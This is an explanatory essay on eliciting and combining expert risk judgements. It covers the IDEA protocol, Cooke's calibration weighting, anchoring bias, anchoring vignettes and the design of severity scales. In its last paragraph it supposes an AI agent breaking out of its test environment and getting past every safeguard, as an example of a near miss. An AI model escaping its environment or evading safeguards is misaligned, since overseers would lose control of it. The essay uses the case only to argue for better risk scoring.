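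In *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, Hemming, Burgman and colleagues advise against showing experts background data before their first estimate, because the experts may anchor on it. They recommend introducing the data during the discussion. EFSA instead recommends that experts review all the evidence before estimating, to reduce availability bias, in which a vivid case crowds out the rest.

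For a famous disaster, the IDEA order, which collects estimates before the briefing, seems better. Every expert on the dosing panel has heard of Chernobyl, so a briefing adds little except a number and a reminder. Collecting estimates first also leaves a record of what the experts thought before the briefing. If the median estimated toll rises from 100 to 400 after the panel reads about Bhopal, the chair can ask what the experts learned from the gas leak that applies to dosing software.

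The best evidence on performance comes from Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*. They asked 76 people, in eight groups, to predict 14 quantities on the Great Barrier Reef, such as starfish numbers and water temperature, and later compared the predictions with the measurements. Of the 58 people who completed both rounds, 44 changed at least one best guess, and 36 of those became more accurate overall. Six of the eight groups ended up more accurate than three quarters of the individuals. The groups' ranges were meant to contain the truth 80% of the time. The median group's ranges contained it for 69% of the quantities in the first round and 77% in the second.

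The improvements were small, and every group had a discussion, so the study can't separate the effect of discussion from that of a second try. It also didn't vary the numbers people saw first, so it didn't test the protocol's effect on anchoring. Earlier research did find that the four-question format reduces overconfidence.

The study also found that neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted accuracy, and that the most accurate participants were not those whom colleagues had recommended.

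Researchers have already used the protocol on an emerging technology. For *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, participants privately scored a list of emerging issues, discussed them and scored them again. Nobody knows yet how accurate those scores were, and the same will be true of most ratings of new technology for years.

### Weighting experts by their accuracy

Roger Cooke, a mathematician, developed a method for testing experts before relying on their estimates. As well as the real questions, experts answer test questions from their field whose answers the researchers know or will soon know. For each question, they give a median estimate, a low value that should have a 5% chance of being above the true answer, and a high value that should have a 95% chance.

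A perfect judge would find 5% of the true answers below the low value, 45% between it and the median, 45% between the median and the high value, and 5% above. With 20 test questions, that means 1, 9, 9 and 1 answers. A statistical test measures how far an expert departs from this pattern:

D = 2 × Σ n × ln(n / e)

where n is the number of true answers in each part, e is the number expected there, and Σ means adding up the four parts. Suppose an overconfident expert gives ranges so narrow that the counts are 4, 6, 6 and 4. Then D is about 12.4, and a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly only about 0.6% of the time. That 0.006 is the expert's accuracy score, against 1 for somebody who gets exactly 1, 9, 9 and 1. The weight is the accuracy score multiplied by a second score that rewards narrow ranges. Narrow ranges can't rescue the overconfident expert, because the second score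 varies much less than the first.

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, tested the weighting method on 49 studies with 530 experts. They calculated weights from 80% of each study's test questions and scored the weighted panel on the rest. The weighted panel beat an equally weighted one in 42 studies. Overall, the weighted panels were slightly less well calibrated, but their ranges were much narrower.

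Some of their results matter even to panels that don't weight their experts. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The correct number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, while combining their probability curves and taking the median of the result gave a figure close to 200. Across the studies, errors from averaging medians were 1.46 times as large as errors from combining the curves with equal weights.

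Averaging ranges is worse. If one expert is 90% sure that a value lies between 0 and 1 and another is 90% sure that it lies between 10 and 11, the average range is 5 to 6, which both experts think very unlikely.

Critics doubt that a few test questions can tell experts apart. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Bolger and Rowe, who thought ten questions were too few and calculated that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. The usual procedure also gives no weight to experts who score below a cut-off, which is chosen to maximize the panel's score on the test questions. In the simulations in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026), the cut-off left almost all the weight with one or two experts and brought little or no improvement on new questions.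 Weights without the cut-off lowered errors by 13–19% compared with equal weights.

Weighting experts by their answers to test questions doesn't stop them from anchoring. At best, it gives less weight to people whose anchoring shows up in those answers. If the whole panel has just read about Chernobyl, the weights can't correct for its influence. Agreement among the experts isn't reassuring either, since Cooke (2025) found in *Wisdom or Madness* that it doesn't predict how well a panel performs.

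Past disasters could serve as test questions. The dosing panel might estimate how many patients were harmed by little-known faults in infusion pumps and radiotherapy machines, and see the answers only at the end. This would test how well the experts judge the amount of harm a system does when it fails, which is the skill that matters. Famous accidents wouldn't work, because experts would remember the tolls. The approach is untested as a protection against anchoring, and the test answers could become anchors themselves.

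### Why keep reference events at all?

If a panel never mentions a past disaster, each expert will choose one privately, as the two experts did when one thought of CrowdStrike and the other of Bhopal. A shared set of examples at least lets everyone see and question the comparison. Examples also clarify words such as "severe" and show what is possible. For instance, TEPCO's trial calculation based on the 869 earthquake gave a tsunami about three times as high as the one in Fukushima Daiichi's original design.

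Bystranowski and colleagues, as quoted by Palo Alto University, similarly suggest giving judges a relevant figure, such as the average award in cases of the same type, as a useful anchor. A risk panel could likewise see the range of tolls from many software failures instead of one memorable toll.

### Anchoring vignettes

Survey researchers can use fixed examples to correct for differences in how people use a scale. In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, King, Murray and colleagues (2004) asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in what their government did. The Chinese respondents rated their influence higher than the Mexican respondents did, although Mexico had competitive elections and China did not. Everyone also rated the influence of several invented people, whose situations were described in "anchoring vignettes".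 The term refers to fixing the scale in place and is unrelated to anchoring bias. When the researchers compared each person's self-rating with their ratings of the invented people, the order of the countries reversed.

Suppose two experts rate the dosing software on a five-level scale that uses only words, and also rate three invented accidents:

| Case | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty alarms on heart monitors kill 10 patients | 1 | 2 |
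| A mislabelled drug kills 150 patients | 2 | 4 |
| A contaminated vaccine kills 2,000 people | 4 | 5 |
| **The dosing software** | **3** | **4** |

Expert A thinks the dosing software is worse than Expert B does, even though A rates it 3 and B rates it 4. A puts it between the mislabelled drug and the contaminated vaccine, while B puts it level with the mislabelled drug. To compare the two experts, an analyst replaces each rating with its position among the three cases. Position 1 is below the first case, 2 is level with it, 3 is between the first and second, and so on up to 7, which is above the third. The dosing software is at 5 for A and 4 for B.

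The correction works only if experts understand the invented vignettes alike and use the scale for them in the same way as for real cases. It removes differences in how experts use the levels, not differences in what they believe. If reading about Chernobyl makes an expert rate everything one level lower, the vignette ratings fall too, and the dosing software keeps its position relative to them. If it makes the expert expect more deaths from the software, that position rises, and the vignettes can't show whether the rise is justified. A panel could therefore use vignettes to help separate scale distortion from a real change of mind.

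Vignettes add little where experts can simply estimate deaths or money. They would be more useful for harms without a natural unit, such as the damage AI might do to democracy. Experts could rate three invented cases along with the real risk:

- AI-generated calls give voters in one town the wrong polling date.
- Forged videos force a country to repeat a national election.
- A government uses AI surveillance to arrest opposition leaders and cancels elections.

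If one expert calls the second case "severe" and another calls it "minor", their forecasts of "severe" harm from AI are about different things.

The order of the questions matters too. Hopkins and King (2010), in *Improving Anchoring Vignettes*, found that people used the scale more similarly when they rated the vignettes before rating themselves. But a vignette that includes a death toll could anchor an estimate that follows. The safest order would be numerical estimates, then vignettes, then any ratings in words, though this is a guess from separate experiments, and published tests of vignettes in hazard ratings are hard to find.

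### Better scales

Several reference events at each level should distort ratings less than one famous disaster. The legal studies offer some indirect support, since anchoring seemed weaker when people saw several prominent numbers, but this comparison is between different studies, none of which involved severity scales. The events also need to cover the level's full range. Lockerbie (270 deaths) and the 1953 flood (307) are both near the bottom of British level 4, so a rater who knew only these might think that 900 deaths belonged in a higher level. Adding the 1994 sinking of the ferry *Estonia* in the Baltic, which killed 852 people, would correct that.

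Numerical ranges should have no gaps, because an amount that fits no level can't be rated correctly. The financial column in the AI Delphi study had such gaps. Part of the reason to use numbers instead of words is that combining words can give wrong answers. In an example from EFSA, a "small" share of mosquitoes, meaning 1–15%, survives a spray. A rule for combining words might call the share that survives two sprays "very small", meaning below 1%. But if 15% survive each spray, 2.25% survive both.

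Numbers on a rating scale can also act as anchors. Bystranowski and colleagues found that legal caps on damages act as anchors and may push awards up. A threshold of 1,000 deaths might similarly raise the estimate of an expert who was thinking of 200. Panels can reduce this risk by collecting estimates in deaths or money before the experts see the scale's levels, then having staff convert the estimates to levels. The evidence on legal caps supports this approach, but nobody seems to have tested it on a risk panel.

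Adding levels above the current top one would separate disasters that now share a rating. The fivefold British steps could continue, with level 5 ending at 5,000 deaths and level 6 at 25,000. The argument for this is purely logical, and experiments suggest it has a side effect. EFSA describes research in which people gave lower probabilities to two options when the question listed a third one separately instead of leaving it under "anything else". If experts divide 100 points among the levels, splitting the top level into three may therefore make them think a catastrophe is more likely. An expert who had no idea and spread the points evenly would give 20 to the top level of a five-level scale, but 43 to the top three levels of a seven-level scale. Asking experts to estimate deaths and converting the estimates into levels afterwards also avoids this problem.

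Separate scores for harm done and protections lost would make near misses visible. The nuclear event scale already covers both, but raters keep only the highest score. If an AI agent broke out of its test environment, got past every safeguard and cost £2 million to remove, it might score 1 for harm and 3 for lost protections. A single rating of 3 would make this look like a moderately damaging accident, and a rating of 1 would make it look trivial. No experiment has compared the two ways of scoring, but near-miss research gives some reason to expect a benefit, since people took more precautions when they saw how close the disaster had come.
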